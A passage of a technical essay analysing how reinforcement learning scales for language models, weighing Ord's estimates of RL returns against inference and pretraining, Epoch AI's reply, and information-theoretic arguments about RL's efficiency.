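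The same study gives a reason to doubt that every RL task has a smooth curve. At one stage in Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one as compute increased, then fell behind again. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the networks first learned to fight enemies, then stopped once they discovered that entering a dungeon earned more reward. A network that replaces one skill with another doesn't need to be bigger, and a smaller network gets more practice for the same compute. They concluded that a single scaling law may not apply to all RL environments. Language models trained on many kinds of task at once could plausibly have similar conflicts, but the study didn't test this.

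### How the choice of metric changes the returns

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that a higher test score can come from a higher ceiling, a faster approach to the same ceiling, or a change in the measurement. The choice of metric can also make the same improvement look large or small.

Tan and colleagues' largest model loses 23% of its errors with each tenfold increase in compute. If it gets half the problems wrong, the next tenfold increase adds about 12 percentage points of accuracy, but if it gets a tenth of them wrong, the increase adds only 2.3. Returns therefore appear to shrink on a chart of accuracy, while they are constant on a chart of the logarithm of the error rate. Both charts are accurate, and which one is more useful depends on how much the last few errors matter.

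They can matter a great deal in long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, considered a task in which every step has to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *H* steps with probability *p* to the power *H*. The longest task it can complete with probability *s* is therefore

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, increases that length tenfold, to about 693 steps.

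This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that these assumptions often fail for real models. When they asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, accuracy fell as the task went on. This was partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes were more likely to make new ones, though models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect. The formula's exact numbers therefore aren't a forecast, but small gains in accuracy can still have large practical effects.

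A metric can also hide diminishing returns. If one network scores 101 on every level of a game and another scores 100, the first wins every time and gets a far higher Elo rating, although its score is only 1% higher. Elo has no upper limit, so a steady rise in Elo doesn't mean that performance on the task is rising steadily. Zheng and colleagues chose Elo because the average game score was much harder to predict, and they acknowledged that it is a poor measure of absolute performance.

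In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared a developer whose compute grows quickly with one that spends a fixed amount and benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. They proved that on any metric with an upper limit, the gap between their scores eventually closes, because both approach the same limit. On a metric without a limit, the gap generally lasts unless the metric grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). If each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to the score, the gap keeps widening.

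Fogelson and colleagues gave the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One wants the agent to succeed more often at tasks of a fixed length and will eventually see little difference between the two developers' models. The other wants to give the agent longer and longer tasks and will keep preferring the model from the developer with more compute. The proof doesn't establish how long any gap takes to close, so even on a capped test the developer with less compute could be behind for years.

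However, changing the metric doesn't remove a ceiling that comes from the recipe. The arguments about error rates and long tasks depend on accuracy that keeps approaching 100%. If a model's accuracy per step levels off at 61%, the length of task it can complete levels off too, at one or two steps. Whether the flattening in ScaleRL matters in practice therefore depends less on the metric than on whether developers can keep finding recipes, problems and base models with higher ceilings.

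## How reinforcement learning compares with longer thinking and with pretraining

A developer with spare chips can use them for more RL, for letting the finished model think longer, or for a larger pretraining run. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compared the three in *How Well Does RL Scale?* and concluded that RL improves performance by far the least for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord estimates that an improvement requiring 100 times more inference compute would require 10,000 times more RL compute, and that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. The first estimate is a fair reading of a few charts, most of them about one maths exam. The second relies on a conversion rate between types of compute that Ord's own sources only partly support, and it could easily be wrong by a factor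 of 20.

### The o1 and o3 curves

Ord started with two charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement that plot pass@1 on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. The first varies the compute used for RL, and the second varies the compute used for inference, meaning how long the finished model thinks. Ord read the first as showing a rise from about 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in compute, and the second as showing a rise from about 20% to 80% over the same increase. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 16.5 points for RL and 30 for inference.

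To gain the same 60 points through RL alone, at 16.5 points per tenfold increase, OpenAI would have needed

60 / 16.5 = 3.64 tenfold increases, or 10^3.64 ≈ 4,300 times the compute.

The chart from the o3 launch video shows a similar result. Scores on another version of the exam rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 15.5 points for each. At that rate, a gain of 60 points would take about 7,400 times the compute. Ord rounded these figures to 10,000, which gives the simple rule that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference. Without rounding, the ratio is 1.8 or 1.9 to one, so the rounding makes little difference.

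The same rule implies that ten times as much RL helps a model about as much as letting it think three times as long. Ord checked this against charts that compare OpenAI's models at different answer lengths. o3 reached the same scores as o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3's scores with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a coding test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

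Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 also showed this inference slope on a mock version of AIME, as did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. At this slope, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises a score from 20% to 80%. Ord acknowledged that some models level off below 80% or climb more slowly.

### Problems with the two-to-one ratio

OpenAI published the original o1 charts without numbers on the compute axis, which Epoch AI gave as one reason for caution in a February 2026 reply to Ord. Ord had already dealt with much of this problem. His November 2025 version of the argument, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a later OpenAI chart with relative amounts of compute on the axis and confirms the hundredfold range. The absolute amounts remain unknown, but calculating a slope requires only the ratios.

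Reading scores off a chart with few data points is a larger source of error. If o1's score actually rose from 30% to 70%, the slope would be 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the multiplier would be 1,000 instead of 4,300.

Ord also knew of no RL curves from OpenAI for tests other than AIME. Slopes can differ greatly between tests, even within one training run. In Cheng and colleagues' maths and coding run, the slope on AIME 2024 was twice as steep as on AIME 2025 and almost five times as steep as on LiveCodeBench. That run was far smaller than o1's, so the ratios may not hold for o1, but they are a good reason not to treat the AIME slope as the return to RL in general.

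Ord's slope is for longer reasoning in a single attempt. Epoch AI noted that a developer can also use inference compute to sample many attempts and pick one, so the total returns to inference might be better than Ord estimated. A vote among 64 attempts added nine points to o1's AIME score, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 raised the score from 74% to 93%. These gains are modest, at about five or six points per tenfold increase in attempts, partly because a model that already scores 74% has little room to improve.

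A more basic difficulty is that RL and longer thinking are not separate inputs, because RL also lengthens a model's answers. If OpenAI did not limit the length of o1's reasoning at any stage of training, some of the gain on the RL chart came from extra inference, and RL's effect at a fixed answer length was smaller than it appears. The inference chart has the opposite problem, because it describes a model that RL had already trained to use a long reasoning trace. Without that training, extra thinking time would probably have helped much less.

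Ord had tried to separate the two effects a few weeks earlier, in the essay on inference scaling. Ord plotted the scores of the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 against the number of tokens it wrote, and compared them with the score of what was probably its base model, the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The base model fell slightly below the reasoning model's line, and Ord counted that gap as the benefit of RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement came from moving along the line to answers up to 30 times as long, and Ord counted it as the benefit of inference.

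| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had previously used the same data to attribute about half of the gain to each source. They credited RL with everything the reasoning model achieved with its thinking mode turned off. But even in that mode, the model's answers were about twice as long as the base model's, so Ord's method separates the effects better.

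Ord's split is useful for working out running costs, but it is a misleading measure of what a developer would lose without RL. Most of the gain in the third column also depended on RL having taught the model to reason at length, and Ord agrees that RL "unlocked" the longer chains. A developer that couldn't run the RL stage would therefore lose much of the gain in both columns.

Longer thinking can't always replace RL. Epoch AI agreed with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with more thinking, adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL. But it pointed out that RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference, including many of the software tasks used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The exchange rate of 100 to 10,000 applies only where both methods work.

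Comparisons between finished models also have weaknesses. OpenAI's chart gives the ratio of RL compute between o1 and o3, but the company hasn't disclosed a similar figure for GPT-5. Ord said that GPT-5's results would fit a further tenfold increase, but that increase is assumed, so the comparison can't test it. Ord also warned in the earlier essay that comparing released models inflates the apparent benefit of RL, because developers improve other things between releases. If better data accounts for part of o3's advantage over o1, then a tenfold increase in RL improved results by less than a threefold increase in thinking would.

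### The millionfold estimate

Ord also compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cited two earlier studies for the claim that increasing training compute 100 times gives the same improvement as increasing inference compute 1,000 times, which is three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, matching one GPT step would take six, or a millionfold increase in RL compute.

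Ord illustrated the scale of a millionfold increase using the 200,000 GPUs on which xAI trained Grok 4. Such an increase would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres the size of the original, and powering them would take five years' worth of the world's electricity.

Because the calculation adds up tenfold increases, a small change in the exchange rate has a large effect on the answer. The thousandfold figure is a larger problem than the rounded slopes, but even with that figure, using the unrounded slopes reduces the million to about 280,000 for the o1 chart, or 640,000 for o3.

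In one of the two studies, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, in which a network plays against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. Jones then varied how many positions some of the networks examined per move on a 9×9 board. With ten times more training compute, a network needed about 15 times less inference compute to play equally well, so a hundredfold increase in training replaced about 225 times as much inference (15 × 15), not 1,000 times. Doubling the number of tenfold increases squares the multiplier, so Jones's rate gives about 51,000 times more RL for a GPT-sized step, a twentieth of Ord's figure.

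Jones's training was also a form of RL. AlphaZero networks start from random play and learn entirely from their own games, with no pretraining on text or human moves, so Jones's result is odd support for a claim about pretraining. In Hex, ten times more RL compute improved play as much as fifteen times more inference compute, while in Ord's reading of the o1 charts it matched only about three times more. Hex is far simpler than language, and AlphaZero's search gives the network detailed guidance on every move, which a single right-or-wrong score for a long answer does not. Still, the Hex result is evidence that RL doesn't have to scale worse than inference.

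In the other study, published in 2023 before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI looked at several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that they "can't give precise numbers" for the general case, because the techniques and subjects vary. As a rule of thumb, they expected one or two tenfold increases in inference to save a developer about one tenfold increase in training. The thousandfold figure is the middle of that range.

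A more recent estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to its *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, and models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is very close to Jones's result, though MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders. The ratio of inference compute is probably lower, since models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token.

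In an earlier essay for the research group Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord gave a broader range, writing that a tenfold increase in inference often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 tenfold increases in pretraining. The table converts each rate into the RL increase needed for a GPT-sized step, using Ord's rule that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference.

| Source of the exchange rate | Inference increase equal to 100 times more training | Implied RL increase |
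|---|---|---|
| Ord's October 2025 essay | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Jones, Hex | 225 | about 51,000 |
| MIRI, GPQA Diamond | about 210 | about 43,000 |
| Ord's earlier range | 100 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000,000 |

Even the smallest of these is a hundred times the increase in pretraining compute that it would replace. The direction of Ord's conclusion is therefore correct if the o1 slope is right, but nobody knows enough to give a figure as specific as "a millionfold". Every figure in the last column also depends on extending a slope from one maths exam well beyond the range of the chart. At 30 points per tenfold increase, a thousandfold increase in inference would add 90 points, so no model starting above 10% could make the full gain on that exam.

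Training and inference also may not replace each other so smoothly. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five of the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models simple tasks of adjustable size, such as adding a list of numbers. On the addition task, doubling the number of parameters increased the typical length of list a model could handle by a factor of about 1.6. But when the models answered correctly, the larger ones didn't use noticeably fewer tokens than the smaller ones.

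If this holds more widely, a bigger model can solve harder problems but doesn't save much thinking on problems a smaller one can already solve. The number of steps might depend mostly on the task. However, all five models learned to reason by imitating R1, so they may have learned from it to write similar amounts.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's reply of February 2026, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, accepts much of Ord's account, including that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs productively. Its first main objection is that the evidence on RL returns is too thin to support the 10,000-fold figure, and that returns have probably improved since o1 and o3. The second is that even if harder tasks need a lot of inference at first, the cost soon falls.

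On returns, Epoch AI pointed to ScaleRL, whose scores rose more than twice as steeply as those of a GRPO recipe on comparable tests. If a better algorithm doubled the slope on the o1 chart to 33 points per tenfold increase in compute, RL would need only 1.8 tenfold increases to add 60 points. Ord's compute multiplier would fall from 4,300 to about 66, and RL would be slightly better than inference.

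But a more efficient algorithm doesn't necessarily have a steeper slope. If it reaches every score with a third of the compute, the whole curve moves to the left, but going from 20% to 80% still takes 4,300 times the compute that it took to reach 20%. Ord's ratio changes only if the algorithm changes the shape of the curve. Some of ScaleRL's advantage did come from a better curve with a higher ceiling. However, the GRPO recipe in that study eventually became unstable, which makes it a poor baseline, and Epoch AI acknowledged that the runs used much less compute than o1 and o3.

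Epoch AI also gives less direct reasons to expect better returns than the o1 chart shows. At first, RL was such a small part of OpenAI's training costs that the company had little reason to make it efficient. Since then, developers have probably improved their algorithms and the range and quality of their training tasks. They have also put much of their effort into applying RL to new subjects instead of pushing maths and coding as far as possible. These reasons are plausible, but none comes with an estimate of how much better the returns would be.

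Ord had partly answered this in the original essay. Other leading companies' models were roughly as good as OpenAI's, which suggested to Ord that none of those companies had found a way to scale RL notably better. This evidence is weak unless we know how much compute each company used, because a company could match OpenAI's scores with much less RL, or with more RL and a worse base model. Ord commented on Epoch AI's reply before publication, so the disagreement is probably not a misunderstanding. It is mostly about how far a few early curves can predict later ones.

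### The falling cost of a fixed score

Epoch AI has better data for its argument about costs. Its example was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 achieved the same score with about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's rough estimate for the overall trend was a five- to tenfold fall each year.

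The fall has several causes. Developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, find ways to generate each token with less computation, and train models to reason more concisely. Newer chips also do more operations per dollar.

Epoch AI's estimate had risen by September 2026. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen about 13-fold a year across five tests of maths, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If costs fell 13-fold a year, an answer that is 100 times too expensive when a model first produces it would become affordable in a little under two years.

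The cost of reaching a given score falls faster for maths than for games, and the decline slows with time. When a score is first reached, its cost is falling at a rate of about 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggested that companies may briefly charge extra for a new capability before competition forces the price down. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins, and compute per answer falls more slowly than the price.

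Other ways of measuring the trend give very different results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. But the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens faster than the price per token fell.

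These findings are compatible. A customer who is happy with last year's performance can switch to a much cheaper model, while one who always moves to the newest reasoning model has to pay for longer traces. Epoch AI is right that the cost of any fixed capability soon falls. Ord's concern still applies to anyone who wants the best results available at the time, including developers competing for the lead.

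### Ord's forecast and progress in 2026

Ord expected the cheap phase of RL scaling to end soon, once RL cost about as much as pretraining. In the October essay, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from a further tenfold increase in RL, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He was slightly more cautious in the November version, allowing for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. He also suggested in October that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, but in November wrote that they may be losing it.

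Progress in 2026 did not slow on the most widely used measures. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That was five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. An Epoch AI data insight from September 2026 had estimated that trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024.

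METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and as high as 27 hours by November 2026, with the later figure measured on a newer and harder set of tasks.

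This record counts against a broad reading of Ord's essays, in which AI progress as a whole was about to run out of ways to use compute. It is much weaker evidence on the narrower claim that RL gives poor returns. Leading companies rarely disclose how much RL they use, and they also change their base models, training data and algorithms between releases, so a better score could come from any of these.

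Longer thinking, which Ord expected to continue, also raises scores on both measures. METR's longer tasks generally require a model to write more and take more steps, so using more inference compute could raise time horizons even if RL returns were falling. Companies have had more capacity for inference. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the chip capacity available for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Small gains in reliability can also cause a steep rise in time horizons, so such a rise doesn't require steep returns to RL compute.

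The fall in the number of tokens needed for a fixed score is more informative. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with an eighth of the tokens, which should not have happened if longer thinking were the only remaining source of progress. The models themselves improved, and the improvement could have come from RL, pretraining or imitation of a stronger model.

The timing of the forecast is another reason for caution. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Going ten times beyond that point would take 15 to 19 months at recent growth in compute spending, so even a company that was already there would finish between about February and June 2027. The strong results of 2026 therefore fall within the period in which Ord still expected RL to deliver another jump.

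Outsiders could test the claim about RL directly if a company published scores for versions of one base model that were trained with different, known amounts of RL and tested with the same limit on reasoning tokens. OpenAI's o1 and o3 training curves are the closest public equivalent for a leading model, and they cover one maths exam.

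## Why reinforcement learning learns little per unit of compute

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated that an hour of RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from than an hour of pretraining, and suggested that this might be why RL needs so much compute. This estimate is roughly right for RL with a single pass-or-fail reward. But it explains less about returns than Ord first thought, because a small amount of information can be very valuable, and getting little information per hour doesn't by itself flatten the curve of performance against compute.

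### Counting the bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the model predicts each token and is then given the correct one. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which Ord used as an upper limit on the information per token. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to roughly 3 once it can predict much of the text from context.

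In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole rollout and then learns at most one bit of information from whether it passed. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord therefore estimated that the model learns less than 0.0001 bits per token.

DeepSeek's figures also suggest that reinforcement learning supplies far less information per unit of compute than pretraining. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits (about 660 kilobytes) in 101,000 GPU-hours, or 52 bits per GPU-hour. *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman of the American AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that typical training text contains around one bit per token. At that rate, V3's pretraining supplied 5.6 million bits per GPU-hour, about 100,000 times as many. Per operation, it supplied about 14,000 times as many if R1-Zero's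 rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens. The ratio is larger per GPU-hour because generating text uses chips inefficiently.

How much of this information a model keeps is less certain. Ord checked the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which has about 10¹² parameters (3 × 10¹³ bits of storage) and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. But his check assumes that all of this storage holds knowledge. Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would have kept only 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times Ord's upper limit for RL.

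### Why easy and hard tasks waste compute

Most rollouts supply less than a full bit. An outcome with probability *q* carries −log₂ *q* bits, so a surprising result carries more than an expected one. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, a success carries −log₂ *p* bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − *p*). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

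When the model's chance of success, *p*, is 0.5, either outcome carries one bit, so the average is 1 bit per attempt. At *p* = 0.1, a success carries 3.32 bits and a failure 0.15, so the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.47 bits. At *p* = 0.001, a success carries almost 10 bits but happens only once in a thousand attempts, so the average is 0.011 bits. The average is equally low for a task that the model solves 99.9% of the time.

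| Chance of solving the task | Most bits per rollout, on average | Rollouts needed per bit | Groups of 16 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 2 | 81% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.081 | 12 | 15% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 | 88 | 1.6% |

The last column gives the share of groups from which GRPO can learn, which is 1 − *p*ᴺ − (1 − *p*)ᴺ for groups of *N* rollouts.

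Schulman showed why an update to billions of parameters contains at most one bit of information about the task. The update is the advantage multiplied by a direction. The direction depends only on the text, which the model wrote before receiving a score. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so the update can't contain more information about the task than the advantage does.

Several teams have measured how much compute is wasted. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, found that all eight rollouts passed or all eight failed in 51.3% of groups in a maths run, even after the team had removed the easiest problems. When they trained software agents, only 26 to 31 of the 64 groups in a typical batch were useful. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a maths run in which the wasted share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. In *Selective Rollout* (2026),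 the share averaged 42% for an agent doing simulated household tasks, and it fell gradually as the model began to solve tasks it had always failed. The waste can therefore grow or shrink during training, depending on how hard the tasks are to begin with.

Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu also tried to push success rates towards 50%. When a model mostly failed a task, they started new attempts partway through an earlier success. When it mostly passed, they started partway through a failure, so that the model had to recover. Their method reached roughly the standard method's best coding score 2.01 times as fast with a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.55 times as fast with a 32-billion-parameter one, partly because the model didn't have to regenerate the reused text. In a smaller maths experiment, training was 1.92 times as fast when they adjusted both hard and easy tasks, but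 only 1.13 times as fast when they adjusted just the hard ones, which suggests that overly easy tasks were a large part of the problem.

### What a few bits can do

At most 5.3 million bits of training signal raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The number of bits therefore doesn't limit how much a model can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between a perfect candidate and a poor one, which takes only one bit.

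Ord acknowledged that some bits are worth more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a blog post from July 2026, makes this its main reply to Ord. It argues that pretraining supplies far more bits than RL, but that most of them concern details irrelevant to the task and act as noise, while RL's few bits all concern success. The post also notes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps.

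The post's other evidence is weaker. It notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than RL, although fine-tuning uses every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is whether each attempt passed, which is again at most one bit per attempt. The comparison shows that RL makes better use of that bit, which is consistent with Ord's count.

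If RL supplies so little information, a model should need few adjustable parameters to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. A run on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplies at most one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits in total. The smallest possible add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. In supervised training, small add-ons fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

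In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. This raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. They think RL can use smaller updates because features of a rollout that help the model succeed are correlated with the reward, while irrelevant features average out over many attempts. A worked solution doesn't mark which of its tokens matter, so supervised training has to store all of them.

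The 13-parameter result is less dramatic than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K without this training, so much of the gain may come from learning the expected format or answer length. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. In a version of Qwen specialised in maths, training 196 parameters gave only 29% of the average gain from training all of them.

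Other studies suggest that RL makes only a small change to a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), RL altered as little as 5% of a model's parameters. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an add-on with under 0.5% of the parameters could match an RL-trained model's accuracy on two maths tests after learning from that model on 100 problems. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), increasing the rank from 1 to 32 made little difference, and performance collapsed at 128 and above, although different training settings might have prevented that. These results fit Ord's count, but they don't show how much compute a developer needs to find the right small change.

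Ord attributed RL's success to its teaching narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches an enormous range of things at once. If so, RL should produce fewer unplanned abilities like those that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4. Tan and colleagues found that RL on maths barely improved coding or science, which supports this. The July 2026 post agrees that RL's gains are narrow, but argues that pretraining doesn't generalise far either and only seems to because its text covers so much. On that view, a developer could get broader gains by applying RL to a broader set of tasks.

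### A lower curve or a flatter one

In the later paper on scaling, Ord wrote that RL's poor returns fit with its information inefficiency. A reader objected, in an online discussion of the October essay, that a constant inefficiency would lower the curve without flattening it. Suppose a score rises with compute *C* as *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*. If each unit of compute is only a ten-thousandth as informative, the score becomes

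*a* + *b* log₁₀(*C*/10,000) = (*a* − 4*b*) + *b* log₁₀ *C*.

The score is 4*b* points lower at every level of compute, but a tenfold increase in compute still adds *b* points. The slope falls only if the information per unit of compute declines during training. Ord agreed that the original explanation implied the wrong shape for the curve.

Ord then suggested that lengthening rollouts could reduce the gain from additional compute. R1-Zero's rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over its first 8,000 training steps, or roughly one token per step. If rollout length is proportional to the number of steps so far, the compute needed for *T* steps is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + *T*, or about *T*²/2. A developer with 100 times the compute can then run only 10 times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute adds half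 as much to the score as it would with rollouts of constant length.

The effect was slightly weaker for R1-Zero because its rollout length started at 500 tokens instead of zero. Going from 800 steps to 8,000 took about 51 times as many tokens, which would reduce the slope to 58% of its original value.

Ord estimated that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain. Longer rollouts could explain a factor of about two. One reader guessed that the true ratio is 1.5 to 2, in which case a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute instead of a million times as much.

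The halved slope also depends on the assumption that a model learns the same amount from each training step, however long the rollouts are. That may be too pessimistic, since longer reasoning lets a model solve harder problems, and longer rollouts raised the ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments. There is still good reason to expect a shallower slope when rollouts keep growing, but developers can partly control the size of the effect by limiting rollout length.

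### Denser feedback

A developer can supply more than one bit per rollout by giving partial credit. If a coding task has ten tests and the reward is the number passed, the reward has eleven possible values and carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits. Ord noted that a 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Feedback on every step or token raises the limit much further, because the number of bits can grow with the length of the rollout. *SRPO* (2026) reports that training with feedback at every token, as when a teacher model corrects the text, matches ordinary RL with 10 to 100 times fewer updates. But rollouts are often thousands of tokens long, so performance doesn't rise in proportion to the bits supplied.

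More detailed scoring may also improve results very little. Wilhelm trained a 3-billion-parameter model with five reward systems on roughly the same compute budget. The simplest checked only the final answer, and the most elaborate used a 7-billion-parameter model to score the reasoning steps. Their best accuracies on two maths tests ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%. The most elaborate system beat the simplest by 0.6 points, or three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Running the scoring model also used compute that could have gone to rollouts and updates, and relying on such a model risks reward hacking. However, the rollouts were at most 2,048 tokens long, and denser feedback should matter more when they are longer.

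### Jobs that last hours

Agent tasks make the information problem worse because a model may use tools and write text for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, counting input and output. Ord guessed that tasks at the limit of o3's ability, which took people about an hour and a half, needed around a million output tokens. A model training on such tasks would get less than one bit of information per million tokens. The writer Steve Newman, whom Ord cited, pointed out that a model learning to run month-long projects would get only one bit a month.

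R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a million tokens each, or half of V3's pretraining compute, instead of 0.5% at 10,000 tokens each. The maximum number of bits the model could learn from the rewards is the same in both cases.

Extra chips also can't easily shorten long jobs. Each R1-Zero training step took just over a minute. If each step had to wait an hour for its rollouts, 10,400 steps would take 14 months. Developers can update the model while older rollouts are still running, but according to the July 2026 post, RL on language models is very sensitive to out-of-date rollouts.

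Training on shorter tasks saves some of this compute, but a model that already solves them 99% of the time gets only 0.08 bits of information from each attempt, which is a particular problem for developers who want very reliable agents. Developers can also score intermediate results, such as whether a program compiles or passes its first tests. An agent also receives a lot of other information as it works, including error messages and the contents of files. The usual algorithms train only on the final reward, but Thinking Machines points out that an algorithm that also learned to predict these observations might learn far more from each rollout.

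Longer tasks have not stopped progress so far. The doubling time of METR's time horizons has even fallen, from the seven months that Ord cited to 3.6 months. Developers may have found denser feedback, skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones, or developers may have used much more compute. They haven't published enough about their training for outsiders to tell which.

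## How gains from reinforcement learning depend on pretraining

RL strengthens whatever a model did in its successful attempts, so pretraining must first produce a model that sometimes succeeds. Researchers disagree about how much RL can add after that. Some argue that it only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, which they call sharpening. Others argue that it can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, which is called discovery. If RL only sharpens, the base model sets a limit that more RL compute can't raise, and a developer that reaches that limit needs more pretraining.

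### Telling sharpening from discovery

Pass@1 can't distinguish the two, but pass@k can. Take a made-up test with ten problems:

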